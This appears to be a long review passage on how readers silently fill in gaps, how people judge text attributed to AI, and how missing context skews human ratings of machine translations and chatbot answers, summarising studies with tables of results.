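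But the original theory also had to change. A 2016 study by Poppels and Levy found that people often correct "The package fell from the floor to the table", even though the correction takes four separate insertions and deletions. Supporters of the theory now count a swap of two words as a single error. They add that people rarely suspect a swap across the main verb, because a writer would notice a mistake like a ball kicking. The revised theory fits the results, and Zhan and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern in Mandarin. But the changes also make the theory easier to fit to whatever readers do. A defender of shallow reading could reply that readers notice a kicking ball simply because it is so strange.

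Brain recordings can also help show whether readers correct an error or never register it. Gibson describes an experiment in which 24 people read sentences about a storyteller who could turn any incident into an amusing "antidote", where the writer evidently meant "anecdote". The word produced a P600, a late electrical response that Gibson's team interprets as a sign of correction. There was no P600 when the word was "hearse", which doesn't resemble any word that would make sense there. A reader who never registered the error should not respond to "antidote" in this way, so at least some readers detect and correct it. Other researchers dispute this interpretation and link the P600 to consciously noticing that something is wrong.

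In *How do linguistic illusions arise?*, Paape (2024) asked people whether they understood a sentence and whether it was correct. He reasoned that someone who infers the intended meaning should answer "get it, incorrect", while a shallow reader should answer "get it, correct". The final data covered 355 people and six kinds of misleading sentence. For five of the six, including the one about the candle, "get it, incorrect" was the more common of the two answers, so most people who understood these sentences had noticed the fault.

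Paape told his participants to look out for errors and had no group without that instruction, so he could not measure its effect. Graders could try adapting his two questions by saying separately what they think an answer means and whether it says so. The method does not identify silent inference, because a reader who corrects a sentence without noticing would also answer "get it, correct". Paape assumed that his task made inferences conscious, and a statistical model built on that assumption predicted the data better than one that allowed for unconscious corrections.

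The dispute is not settled. *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* (2025) describes another possibility, that people understand the sentence correctly and go wrong only when they answer the question about it. Paape thinks that inference and shallow reading compete within the same reader, and that the kind of sentence affects which one they do. His sixth kind was "No test is too difficult to fail". Difficulty makes a test easier to fail, so "too difficult to fail" makes no sense, but people judged the sentence both understandable and correct more than 75% of the time. They accepted it about as often as a version that did make sense, even though they had been told to watch for mistakes.

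## Reading messages that are said to come from an AI

Readers repair a sentence more when they expect its author to mean something sensible. To test whether they expect this as much of an AI as of a person, researchers can give two groups the same text, tell one group that an AI wrote it and the other that a person did, and compare how they interpret it. Grice's cooperative principle assumes a speaker with intentions, so people might read a machine's words more literally. In some experiments they do, but in others they readily fill in what the machine leaves out.

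### A game with four permitted words

Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2024), in *Capable but not cooperative?*, used a guessing game in which the participant sees three objects and a one-word message that refers to one of them. In their example, two of the objects are a red square and a red circle, and the message is "red". The participant knows that the sender can use only the words "red", "green", "circle" and "triangle". Literally, "red" fits both red objects. But a sender who meant the circle could have sent "circle", and "square" is not an allowed word, so the message implies the square.

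Participants divided 100 points among the three objects according to how likely the sender was to mean each one. How many points the square deserves depends on what the participant assumes about the sender:

| Assumption about the sender | Chance of "red" if the sender means the square | Chance of "red" if the sender means the circle | Points for the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; the participant only checks which objects are red | not considered | not considered | 50 |
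| Picks any true word at random | 1 | 1/2 | 67 |
| Always picks the clearest word | 1 | 0 | 100 |

Mayn and colleagues told 40 people that ChatGPT had sent the messages, and these people gave the implied object 60.4 points on average. In an earlier study with the same game, people gave it 70.8 points when they believed the sender was an adult and 56.8 when they believed it was a four-year-old child. A purely literal reading would give the object 50 points, so people added about half as many points for ChatGPT as for an adult.

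Afterwards, the researchers explained the reasoning a good sender needs and asked participants how likely it was that ChatGPT could do it. The average answer was 4.05 out of 5, so participants generally thought ChatGPT probably could. But most of those who gave the top mark had just given the implied object very few points.

Mayn and colleagues suggest that people may believe ChatGPT could choose the most helpful word without believing that it would. But this distrust can't explain the whole result. Even a sender who picks true words at random justifies 67 points, and participants gave fewer. They did almost perfectly when only one object fitted, so they didn't doubt that the messages were true. Some probably never considered which other words the sender could have used. Half said they had guessed between the two objects, as did 16 of the 40 people in the adult condition. The researchers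 also think some participants saw the inference only when the questionnaire explained it.

People may also make less effort to work out what a machine intends. Mayn and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which people describing objects took less account of what their partner could see when the partner was a computer than when it was a human. The difference disappeared when the experimenters presented the computer as a collaborator with a shared goal.

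The comparison with the adult is weaker than it looks, because the two groups took part in separate studies. With 40 people in each group and a wide spread of scores, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 19 points. The participants also had little experience with ChatGPT, and people who now use a chatbot every day may read its messages differently.

### Irony and nonsense

Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, compared the two kinds of author within one study. Their 59 participants read short dialogues in Mandarin. In one, somebody says that they ate fried chicken all day and gets the reply "You ate so healthily!" The researchers told 30 participants that a person had written the replies and 29 that an AI companion had. Participants later said whether each reply fitted what came before it, and classified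 the ones that did not:

| Reason given for the odd reply | Person as author | AI as author |
|---|---|---|
| Irony | 842 (70%) | 634 (55%) |
| Misunderstanding | 177 (15%) | 455 (39%) |
| Politeness | 102 (9%) | 40 (3%) |

The percentages are shares of all the ironic dialogues that each group read. Readers gave other reasons for the remaining replies or thought they fit. Irony was the most common reading in both groups, but people were much more willing to assume a mistake when the replies were said to come from an AI. A grader with the same tendency would more often count an odd sentence in an AI's answer as an error and less often look for a sensible meaning behind it.

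Rao and colleagues point out that their scripted replies may have sounded unnatural, and that participants may have been reluctant to accuse a person of misunderstanding. If participants were reluctant, some of the difference comes from tact towards people rather than suspicion of machines. An older study they cite found that people rated irony from an early computer system about as ironic and intentional as irony from a person. The two studies used different methods, so their results do not establish that attitudes have changed.

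Irony is also a demanding test, because the reader has to decide that the author meant the opposite of the words, while a reader who fills in an answer only adds to it.

The researchers also recorded brain activity and found that ironic replies produced a smaller P600, the late response that Gibson's team links to correction, when participants thought an AI had written them. But in an earlier study by the same three researchers, *Comprehending semantic and syntactic anomalies in text attributed to an LLM*, nonsensical sentences produced a larger P600 when people attributed them to an AI. These sentences also produced a smaller N400, an earlier response to words that do not fit, which suggests that people partly expected nonsense from an AI. If the P600 does indicate correction, readers put more effort into correcting an AI's nonsense but less into recovering its irony, which is difficult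 to explain by saying that people are less charitable to AI in general.

### Accepting what an AI takes for granted

Bródy, Rouillard and Asherov (2024) treated conversation as an effort to add to the beliefs both sides share, and asked whether people take part in that effort when the other side is an AI. Their preliminary experiment suggested that people treat language they know to be AI-generated much like human language, with somewhat less trust. They questioned the assumption, made by lawmakers who want labels on AI text, that people will read more carefully once they know its source, and concluded that disclosure alone would not protect readers.

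The preprint *How humans process language (they think) is machine generated* reports that people believed sentences presented as an AI's even when they judged the source unreliable. They also accommodated presuppositions, accepting background facts that the sentences assumed without stating. In a second experiment, people responded in much the same way to an unreliable human source.

These findings seem to conflict with the results of the guessing game, but the two tasks take different amounts of effort. In the game, a reader has to stop and think to infer that "red" means the square. Accommodation, as Lewis described it, is easy, and objecting takes effort. If people put less effort into reading a machine's messages than a person's, they will miss the subtler hints but still accept what the messages presuppose. They would then be less charitable in the game and no more critical elsewhere.

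Silent repair is probably more like accommodation than like the game. An expert on visas who reads that a traveller needs no visa can add the 90-day limit without solving a puzzle. But the comparison is inexact, because readers who accommodate take a fact from the text into their beliefs, while readers who repair read their own knowledge into the text. People might do one more readily than the other.

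Labels have also done little to protect people from persuasion. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by an AI and found that labeling it as AI-written did not make it less persuasive. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* describes two experiments with 1,223 people in total. A misleading article affected their reasoning whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a person. A warning beforehand lowered people's general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. A rater who says she distrusts AI may therefore still accept much of what it writes.

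### Completing an assistant's short alerts

Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, tested whether people under time pressure will fill in what an AI's messages leave out. Participants watched 24 changing numbers that described four delivery drones, and clicked on any that became critical. A briefing before each scene told them about some of the problems to come, and an AI assistant spoke alerts during the scene.

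Fifty-eight people had an assistant that kept track of what each participant should already know. If the briefing had led a participant to expect trouble with drone 3's battery, the assistant might say only "battery low". Another 56 people had an assistant that always named the drone and the problem in full, in the order the problems arose.

After an incomplete alert, participants' first click was correct 92.7% of the time. Someone relying only on the words would have been right 29.0% of the time. By the end of the scene, participants had found a problem that the alert could refer to in 95.3% of cases, compared with 97.9% for alerts that named everything. They could also have found problems by reading the numbers on the screen, but they did use what they knew to complete the message. If they had expected a particular value to become critical, the odds that they clicked it first were 58% higher,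 even after the researchers accounted for the number displayed there.

Das and colleagues note that their participants, unlike those in the guessing game, were given the role of the AI's partner and received the same briefing as the assistant. This fits the idea that people make more effort for a machine they are working with. However, every participant in the drone study heard an AI, so the experiment shows that people will complete a machine's messages, but not whether they do so as readily as they would for a person.

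A researcher could easily mistake a deserved rating for an inflated one when the messages being rated are incomplete. Participants called the assistant that left things out helpful in 92.9% of scenes, compared with 83.8% for the one that named everything. The assistant that left things out was in fact more useful, because its shorter alerts left time to report problems the briefing had not covered. Participants with that assistant caught 85.8% of all critical problems, against 78.5% in the other group.

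Participants also sometimes noticed that they were filling in missing information. One described having to "decipher" the missing drone or problem from the briefing, and another complained that partial answers slowed them down. The assistant also had an accurate record of what each listener had learned, so it could leave out what they were able to supply, whereas a chatbot that omits a visa condition usually has no record of what its user knows.

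### Lower marks for text with an AI label

In other experiments, researchers vary the named author but have people judge the text's quality instead of its meaning. Justin Berg, Manav Raj and Rob Seamans ran 16 of these with 27,491 participants for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026). People gave creative writing lower marks when they believed an AI had written it or helped write it. Michigan Ross, Berg's business school, reports an average drop of 6.2% in *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The researchers tried telling the story from another perspective, making the AI seem more human, and describing the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably removed the penalty.

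The researchers attribute the drop to authenticity, because readers found the same writing less authentic when an AI was involved. Authenticity matters less for a factual answer than for a poem, so graders of factual answers may apply a smaller penalty. The experiments ended in June 2024, and the researchers leave open whether the penalty will last.

Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, found a larger effect by showing human and AI texts side by side. Paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk chose the better of two texts, with no labels, correct labels or swapped labels. The 16,200 judgements covered three tasks, and the table gives the share that favoured the AI's text:

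| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording an encyclopedia introduction | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% |
| Summarising a news article | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% |
| Arguing for a position | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% |

Raters preferred an AI's summary 39.2% of the time when they knew an AI had written it and 76.5% of the time when they thought a person had. Without labels, they were close to chance at telling AI writing from human writing in two of the three tasks. Raters saw two opposite labels on one screen and may have assumed that the source was supposed to matter, which could explain part of the gap in preference.

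An AI label doesn't always lower people's ratings. In *A funny companion* (Rao, Wu and Cai, 2025), people rated jokes about equally funny whether they attributed them to an AI or a person. Readers may also like AI writing for its own qualities. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) describes a study by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University in which readers preferred AI-generated stories, especially when they wrongly believed a person had written them.

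The penalty also depends on readers having the source in mind. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) asked 647 people to imagine receiving an email and to judge its sender. Participants thought worse of the sender if they knew an AI had written the email. If AI was not mentioned, they judged the sender almost exactly as if the sender had written every word, although 46% of them had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. Raters of chatbot answers know the source from the start, but after several hundred answers they may no longer think about it.

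Politeness, by contrast, can raise scores. Rao and colleagues recount a 1999 experiment by Nass, Moon and Carney in which people rated a computer's performance higher when that same computer asked for their opinion than when another computer or a paper questionnaire did. This is leniency rather than filling in missing meaning, and it could affect ratings from a thumbs-up button inside a chat window more than those from a separate grading form.

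Zhu and colleagues warn that a preference for text that seems human could distort training on human feedback. But if raters compared two AI answers and marked both down equally, their choice between them wouldn't change, so the bias would affect training only if one answer sounded more like a machine than the other. The model would then learn to sound human, whether or not its answers improved.

### How a generous reading can get a low mark

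A rater judges both what an answer says and how good it is. She can fill in a missing condition without noticing and still mark the answer down because a machine wrote it.

Suppose a strict reader would give a complete answer 8 out of 10 and an incomplete one 4, and suppose an AI label lowers any score by 6.2%. The scores would then be:

| Named author and way of reading | Complete answer | Incomplete answer |
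|---|---|---|
| Person, reader fills the gap | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| AI, reader fills the gap | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| AI, reader does not fill the gap | 7.5 | 3.8 |

In the first two rows, the reader fills in what the answer lacks under both labels. The AI label lowers the score from 8.0 to 7.5, but a strict reader would have given the incomplete answer 3.8, so its score is still inflated by 3.7 points. A researcher who changed only the label might see the drop and wrongly conclude that people read machines strictly.

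To measure how charitably people read machines' answers, researchers would need to write complete and incomplete versions of the same answer, and tell some raters that each version came from an AI and others that it came from a person. If people read machines less charitably, leaving out the condition should lower the AI's marks more than the person's. The creative-writing experiments varied the author but not the completeness of the text. The drone experiment varied how much the assistant said, but it also changed what the assistant reported and when, and it never attributed the messages to a person.

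How charitably people read an answer may also depend on their role. Graders usually read answers meant for somebody else, which is closer to the guessing game than to the drone task. A user working with the AI on her own problem has more reason to work out what it means, and may fill in what is missing from answers that graders mark down.

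## Translation raters who saw one sentence at a time

Machine translation researchers have run a comparison that the experiments with AI labels lacked. They had raters judge translations with and without the surrounding text, to test whether missing text changes their judgments. A 2018 claim by Microsoft prompted the research.

### Microsoft's claim of human parity

Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, reported that Microsoft's system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between raters' scores for machine translations and their scores for human ones. They added that translations at parity could still contain errors, and that the result might not hold for other languages or kinds of text.

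The raters were bilingual crowd workers. They saw one Chinese sentence at a time with one English translation, and moved a slider between 0 and 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. The sentences came in random order, without the rest of the article. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0, the professional translation 68.5, and Google's public service 54.1, so the raters could tell a weak system from a strong one.

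To guard against several known weaknesses of such tests, Hassan and colleagues included deliberately damaged translations, excluded raters who failed to spot them, and repeated the test with other sentences. These checks could not reveal a problem that affected all raters alike, and none of the raters had the full article. Microsoft's system also translated each sentence separately, while a human translator reads the whole text. If reading the whole text improved the human translations, the raters had little chance of noticing.

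### The same system judged by sentence and by article

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested whether the missing context had hidden a difference. They hired professional translators, with 13.7 years of experience on average, to compare the human and machine translations that Microsoft had published and choose the better one or declare a tie.

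The experiment had a two-by-two design. Some raters saw the Chinese source alongside the English translation and judged adequacy, which is how well a translation expresses the meaning of the source. Others saw only the English and judged fluency. Every rater judged both single sentences, shown in random order, and whole articles.

| Quality judged | Text shown | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
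|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Adequacy | Whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency | Single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Fluency | Whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

Excluding ties, adequacy raters chose the human version for 86 of 189 single sentences (45.5%), which is not a significant preference. With whole articles, they chose it 104 out of 178 times (58.4%), a significant preference. The difference between the two shares is also larger than chance would easily produce, if each judgement is independent. That assumption is generous because only two translators supplied the sentence judgements for adequacy. Läubli and colleagues had discarded the other raters' sentence judgements because those raters had also read articles containing some of the sentences. Agreement between raters was also low, with kappas from 0.13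 to 0.32.

One of the articles, six sentences long, was about a new app. The human translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The machine translated the name as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move", so a reader might think the article described three products. A rater who saw only the sentence with "WeChat Move" had little reason to object. But an adequacy rater could have caught "Twitter Move Car" without seeing the rest of the article, because the Chinese sentence names WeChat.

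### Other reasons for the tie

The choice of test sentences also helped the machine. In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) pointed out that half of Microsoft's Chinese test sentences had been translated from English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, and the machine did better on it. When Toral and colleagues reanalysed Microsoft's own ratings, the human translations scored about 5 points higher than the machine's on sentences first written in Chinese. Crowd workers had therefore noticed some of the difference even though they saw only single sentences. The translated test sentences don't explain what Läubli and colleagues found, because they used only articles first written in Chinese.

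The raters' skill mattered too. Toral and colleagues had two professional translators and three bilingual researchers rank the translations. The professionals separated human from machine more clearly and agreed with each other more (a kappa of 0.25 versus 0.13). The researchers seem to have missed errors because they knew less about translation, rather than because they filled in missing meaning. But the professionals who judged single sentences for Läubli and colleagues showed no preference for the human translation on adequacy, so expertise did not make up for not seeing the rest of the article.

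Context does not always count against the machine. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) ordered a second professional translation, heavily edited to read well. Against this version, adequacy raters chose the machine for 34.6% of single sentences and 41.0% of whole articles. The human share also rose, from 46.6% to 50.0%, because ties halved, but the human lead shrank from 12 points to 9. The editing had removed some of the content. In a sample of 150 sentences, 62 of the second translation's lacked words that mattered to the meaning, compared with 34 of the machine's. Raters who have the source can see such omissions in a single sentence, so the full article may have had less to add.

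A larger test supports the original finding. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest between translation systems. In 2018 its raters scored one system's translations from English into Czech above the human version. In 2019 WMT gave raters more context and used only texts originally written in English, and the human version beat the same system. According to Läubli and colleagues, the human version's lead in standardised scores was 11–22% for single sentences, 24% for sentences rated with the document available, and 39% for whole documents.

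### Errors that translators passed without context

In *Towards Document-Level Human MT Evaluation*, Castilho (2021) studied which errors raters failed to mark. Eight professional translators judged Google's translations of 14 short texts from English into Brazilian Portuguese. Each translator rated about half of the 513 sentences one at a time in random order, and the rest with the full text in view.

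Two of the sentences came from a speech that Michelle Obama gave at a London girls' school:

- "We love you." The system chose a singular "you", although she was speaking to all the girls. The four translators who saw the sentence alone gave it full marks for meaning and fluency and marked no error. None of them remarked that the English "you" could be singular or plural, male or female.
- "Thank you so much." The system wrote "Muito obrigado", the form a man uses. A woman says "obrigada". The same four again gave full marks, though one commented that only a wider context could settle the speaker's gender.

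Translators who had the whole speech found errors in both sentences, although one of them failed to take all of the context into account.

Castilho calls such misjudgements "quite common" but does not count them. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *When a Good Translation is Wrong in Context*, do give a rate, for film subtitles that a system had translated from English into Russian one sentence at a time. Their raters first judged sentences singly, then looked again at pairs of neighbouring sentences that had both passed:

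| Verdict on the pair | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one sentence bad by itself | 211 | 11% |
| Both good singly, but bad together | 140 | 7% |
| Good | 1,649 | 82% |

Raters judging one sentence at a time would have missed 140 of the 351 faulty pairs, or 40%. That rate comes from a system that had no access to the previous sentence. Current models can process a whole document, so they should make fewer errors of this kind.

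### Repaired errors and invisible errors

A rater who passes one of these errors may have imagined a context in which the translation is right. Or nothing on the screen may have conflicted with the translation, so that even a rater who assumed nothing would have passed it. Only more information can expose an error of the second kind. An error of the first kind might also come to light if raters could answer "cannot tell" or had to say what they had assumed.

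The examples so far are not all of one kind:

| Translation | What the source sentence shows | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|
| "WeChat Move", with other names elsewhere in the article | The name is acceptable | The inconsistency was invisible |
| "Muito obrigado" | The speaker's gender is open | The rater assumed a man, took the masculine as the default, or never considered it |
| "Twitter Move Car" | The app belongs to WeChat | The rater missed the error or forgave it |

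"Muito obrigado" is the case closest to silent repair. The masculine form "obrigado" implies that the speaker is a man. A rater who accepts this without comment is much like Lewis's hearer, who is told that Fred's children are asleep and accepts that Fred has children. The gap was noticeable, since one of the four translators pointed it out.

In comments from an earlier study, raters also noted gaps. *On the Same Page?* (Castilho, 2020) describes a sentence that began "It would see employees enjoy a three-day weekend", where "it" was a plan mentioned earlier. One translator gave the Portuguese version full marks, while another said it conveyed little of the meaning because there was not enough context to translate "it".

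In the same study, the system used the wrong Portuguese words for "fired" and "box" in a sentence about football. One translator recognised the sport and said none of the meaning had survived, while two others said all of it had. Castilho suspects those two did not realise the sentence was about football. One of them wrote that they could not tell whether "Hazard" was a name, but still gave full marks. That rater was lenient about a gap they had noticed, rather than filling it in without realising.

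The Russian study includes both errors that raters repaired and errors they could not see. Voita and colleagues told raters to accept any fluent sentence that could be a reasonable translation "in some context". One subtitle read "you saw what happened. We all did", and the system translated the second sentence as "We all wanted". To accept that, a rater had to imagine a conversation about who wanted something, so following the instruction meant repairing the error. In other pairs, the system switched from the formal to the informal "you". Either form would have been right if used consistently, so a rater who saw one sentence saw no error to repair. By the published percentages, about 35 of the 140 pairs had a switch of this kind and about 8 had a wrong verb like "wanted".

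Errors that raters could not detect from a single sentence probably do not explain the whole tie between Microsoft's system and the professionals. In the sample of 150 sentences, a bilingual member of the 2020 team found at least one error in 118 of the machine translations and 81 of the original human ones. Only 12 of the machine translations and 6 of the human ones had an error that the team classed as purely one of context. Most of the other errors should have been visible to adequacy raters, who saw the single sentence and its source, yet these raters did not prefer the human version. They may have mentally corrected the errors, overlooked them or thought them minor. The counts of 12 and 6 may also understate how many errors required context to detect, because the person who marked them had the full articles, and some mistranslated names were wrong only because they were inconsistent.

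Raters could know that context was missing and still not flag the sentences that needed it. In Castilho's questionnaire, translators who had rated single sentences largely agreed that the full text would have made them more accurate (an average of 5.12 on a scale from 1 to 6). Yet only one of four mentioned the gender of "obrigado".

None of these researchers asked raters what they had assumed. They could ask translators who had just rated "Muito obrigado" whether the speaker was a man or a woman. A translator who answered "a man" would have inferred that from the translation, while one who answered "I can't tell" would have given full marks deliberately. A second group could rate "Muito obrigada" alone. If both versions got full marks, raters would be accepting whichever gender the translation implied.

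The translation rater also knew less than the person the text was for, whereas the rater in the visa example knew more. Someone who reads the whole news article will see three names for one app, but a rater who sees only one sentence cannot. Similarly, a rater of chatbot answers may not know the user's circumstances.

### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

In 2020, WMT went further and showed raters the whole document while they scored each part. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level* (2021) found that this layout gave better ratings and raised agreement on document scores, but took raters considerably longer. Castilho also recommends scoring each sentence with the full text in view, because her translators agreed poorly when giving a document a single score.

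Agreement between raters would have been a bad basis on its own for choosing a method. On one of Castilho's two test sets, translators who saw single sentences gave the same adequacy score 70% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw the full text. She suspects that raters readily accept a fluent translation of an ambiguous sentence, which would lead them to agree on the wrong score.

Human ratings still determine WMT's official results. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) ranked the systems by automatic measures until human ratings were ready. Those ratings covered 14 language pairs and five kinds of text, mostly in long passages, according to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026). WMT's raters use error span annotation, marking the faulty words and labelling each error minor or major. A more detailed scheme,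 which professional annotators often use, also records the type of error.

WMT (2026) planned to have people rate every system that year, with fewer samples from the weaker ones. The ratings would be contrastive, meaning that raters judge translations against each other. Each text also comes with instructions, and ignoring them counts as an error.

Raters can't mark an error that they correct in their heads without noticing. Seeing two translations side by side might help, since "obrigado" next to "obrigada" shows that there was a choice to make. But the translators in the 2018 retest compared two versions of every sentence, and when they couldn't see the full article, they had no significant preference for the human translation on adequacy.

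## Chatbot answers graded without the user's context

Translators who rated single sentences could at least check each translation against its source. Someone rating a chatbot's reply may not know what the user wanted, because the user explained it earlier in the conversation or never fully explained it. The rater then has to guess, and a generous guess can make a poor answer look suitable.

### Film recommendations judged without the request

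In *Context Does Matter* (2024), Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke varied how much of a conversation raters could see. The replies came from 40 conversations in which one person was looking for a film and another recommended some. Crowd workers in the United States judged the same replies with no earlier messages, with three, or with seven, which the researchers counted as the full history. Three workers judged each reply in each condition. Some workers judged relevance, meaning whether the recommended film met the user's request. Others judged usefulness on a three-point scale and could also read the user's next message.

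Workers called more replies relevant when they saw no history than when they saw some or all of it. In a second round, the researchers again hid the history but added a short substitute for it. Agreement varied a good deal:

| What workers saw besides the current exchange | Kappa, relevance | Kappa, usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Three earlier messages | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Seven earlier messages | 0.70 | 0.56 |
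| The user's first request, copied out | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| A summary by the AI model GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4's statement of what the user wanted | 0.51 | 0.53 |

In one conversation from the set, the user wanted a family film like *Real Steel* or *The Lego Movie*. The recommender suggested *Super*, a violent black comedy about an ordinary man who makes himself a superhero, and called it hilarious. A worker who saw only the recommendation could easily assume the user had asked for a superhero comedy, while one who saw the request might object. But the user showed interest in *Super* in the next message, so someone who read that too might still call the reply useful.

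According to Siro and colleagues, workers without the conversation history gave higher relevance ratings because they had no evidence against a reply and relied on assumptions about what the user had asked for earlier. The effect was strongest when the user's latest message was casual, such as a request for something similar to their first request.

Only the second reason involves filling in missing meaning. As with the translations, a worker who assumed nothing might also have passed the reply, because the form had no option for "cannot tell". Assumptions about what the user wanted could plausibly explain why workers passed the reply, but the researchers did not ask about them.

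Showing workers the user's first request raised their agreement on relevance more than showing them the whole history, which suggests that the request was the main thing they had lacked. But Siro and colleagues note that workers who saw the first request may sometimes have agreed on the wrong label. The researchers had no ratings from the film seekers themselves to check the labels against.

The study was also small, with only 40 conversations. Labels given without any history matched those given with the full history for 61% of replies, and labels given with partial history matched them for 68%. That difference comes to about three replies, so most of the mismatch remained even when workers saw some of the conversation. In addition, people wrote the replies, although the instructions described them as coming from a dialogue system. A human recommender has usually understood the request,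 so it is safer to assume that a reply fits when it comes from a person than when it comes from a chatbot that may have lost track of the conversation.

AI judges showed a similar pattern in *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026). Four models judged whether documents were relevant to a search, and they agreed least when they had only the search query. Spelling out what the searcher needed made them agree more and call a smaller share of documents relevant, though still a larger share than human judges did. This makes it more likely that a missing request raises scores generally, but it can't show that human raters give higher scores because they make assumptions.

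### One question from two different people

A rater can read every word of a query and still lack facts about the asker that a good answer depends on. Such a query is underspecified. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o classify 3,580 queries from five datasets used to compare chatbots. It labelled 76% open-ended, 19% subjective and 18% incomplete, and a query could have several labels. Only 27% called for a specific, concise answer.

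One of their examples is "Is coffee good for you?" A chatbot might reply that coffee contains antioxidants and makes people more alert. That could satisfy a healthy person but would be a bad answer for someone with high blood pressure. Suppose a second answer covers the same benefits more briefly and adds a warning for people with high blood pressure. With invented marks out of 10, the two answers might compare like this:

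| Answer | Healthy user | User with high blood pressure | Average if 30% of users have high blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits only | 8 | 3 | 6.5 |
| Benefits and a warning | 7 | 8 | 7.3 |

A rater can guess correctly about most users and still choose the wrong answer. A rater who pictures a healthy user prefers the first answer, as 70% of users would. But the second answer serves users better on average, because the first serves the other 30% so badly. The rater has overvalued the first answer by 1.5 points and undervalued the second by 0.3.

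Here the rater may read the answer exactly as written but add something to the question, whereas in the visa example she adds the 90-day limit to the answer. Telling her to grade only the answer's text would not help, because she would still need to decide who was asking.

### What happens when raters get the context

Malaviya and colleagues supplied the missing facts as follow-up questions with answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes". AI models wrote the questions and possible answers, then picked one answer for each question. The researchers kept 1,881 queries that three models all judged to need context, with about nine follow-up questions each. People who checked a sample found about 76% of the questions important. The context was realistic, but it did not come from the people who wrote the queries.

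The researchers then compared three pairs of chatbots in three settings. In the usual one, neither the chatbots nor the raters had context. In the second, the chatbots answered without context but the raters saw it. In the third, both had the context. For each pair and setting, three people judged the answers to each of 100 queries. The table shows how often the majority preferred each chatbot; the remaining cases were ties.

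| Chatbots compared | No context | Only raters had context | Both had context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40% / 49% | 41% / 51% | 53% / 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet / Llama 3.1 405B | 59% / 38% | 46% / 36% | 56% / 24% |
| Gemma 2 27B / Jamba 1.5 Large | 39% / 54% | 37% / 50% | 49% / 34% |

The human ranking reversed for two of the pairs, but only when the chatbots had the context and could write new answers. The reversal therefore reflects how well each chatbot adapted to a particular user, and is not evidence that raters had misjudged the original answers. When people judged answers written without context, learning about the user hardly changed their preferences in those two pairs. Claude's lead over Llama did fall from 21 points to 9, but with so few queries this could be chance.

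AI judges reacted more strongly to the context than human graders did. When they had it, the leader changed in all three pairs, although the answers were the same. Malaviya and colleagues think AI judges check each stated requirement more systematically than people do.

Context also seemed to help human raters agree. The researchers measured the average share of raters who sided with the majority, so 67% means that typically two out of three agreed. Without context, the figures for the three pairs were 66–71%. They rose to 71–75% when only the raters had context, and to 74–76% when the chatbots had it too. Only one of these six increases was statistically significant for the human raters, while all six were for the AI judges.

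When shown the context, raters and AI judges also gave style, length and tone as reasons less often, by 5 to 7 percentage points, and relevance and correctness more often. But before choosing, the raters who saw context also had to say whether each answer met each of the user's requirements. This alone could have drawn their attention to content, much as looking for specific errors first changed overall scores in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. Separating the two effects would require another group of raters who see the context without the checklist.

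The experiment also cannot show whether missing context inflates scores, because a rater who overrated both answers equally would still choose the same one. Scores for single answers would show this, and Malaviya and colleagues collected some, mostly from an AI judge, for answers that GPT-4o wrote without context. The judge found these answers more relevant for Western, high-income, and young or middle-aged users than for others. Human scores for 25 queries per trait correlated moderately with the judge's for age (0.65) and culture (0.53) but weakly for income (0.28). If the pattern is real, a rater who imagines a user from one of the favored groups will tend to score an answer written without context higher than it deserves for other users.

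### Instructions to infer what the user wanted

Raters often guess because they are instructed to. For InstructGPT, OpenAI asked contractors to infer what each prompt's writer had intended. Its instructions counted it as helpful to answer the question a user meant to ask, even if the user had asked the wrong one, and to avoid assuming extra context unless the task implied it. Contractors therefore had to guess at the user's purpose, but were supposed to favour answers that did not assume too much.

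Later instructions to raters vary. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) told raters to prefer clearer answers, penalise irrelevant information, and use "slightly better" only for small differences and matters of personal preference. Siro and colleagues asked workers to imagine they were evaluating a dialogue system, while other researchers have asked raters to put themselves in the user's place.

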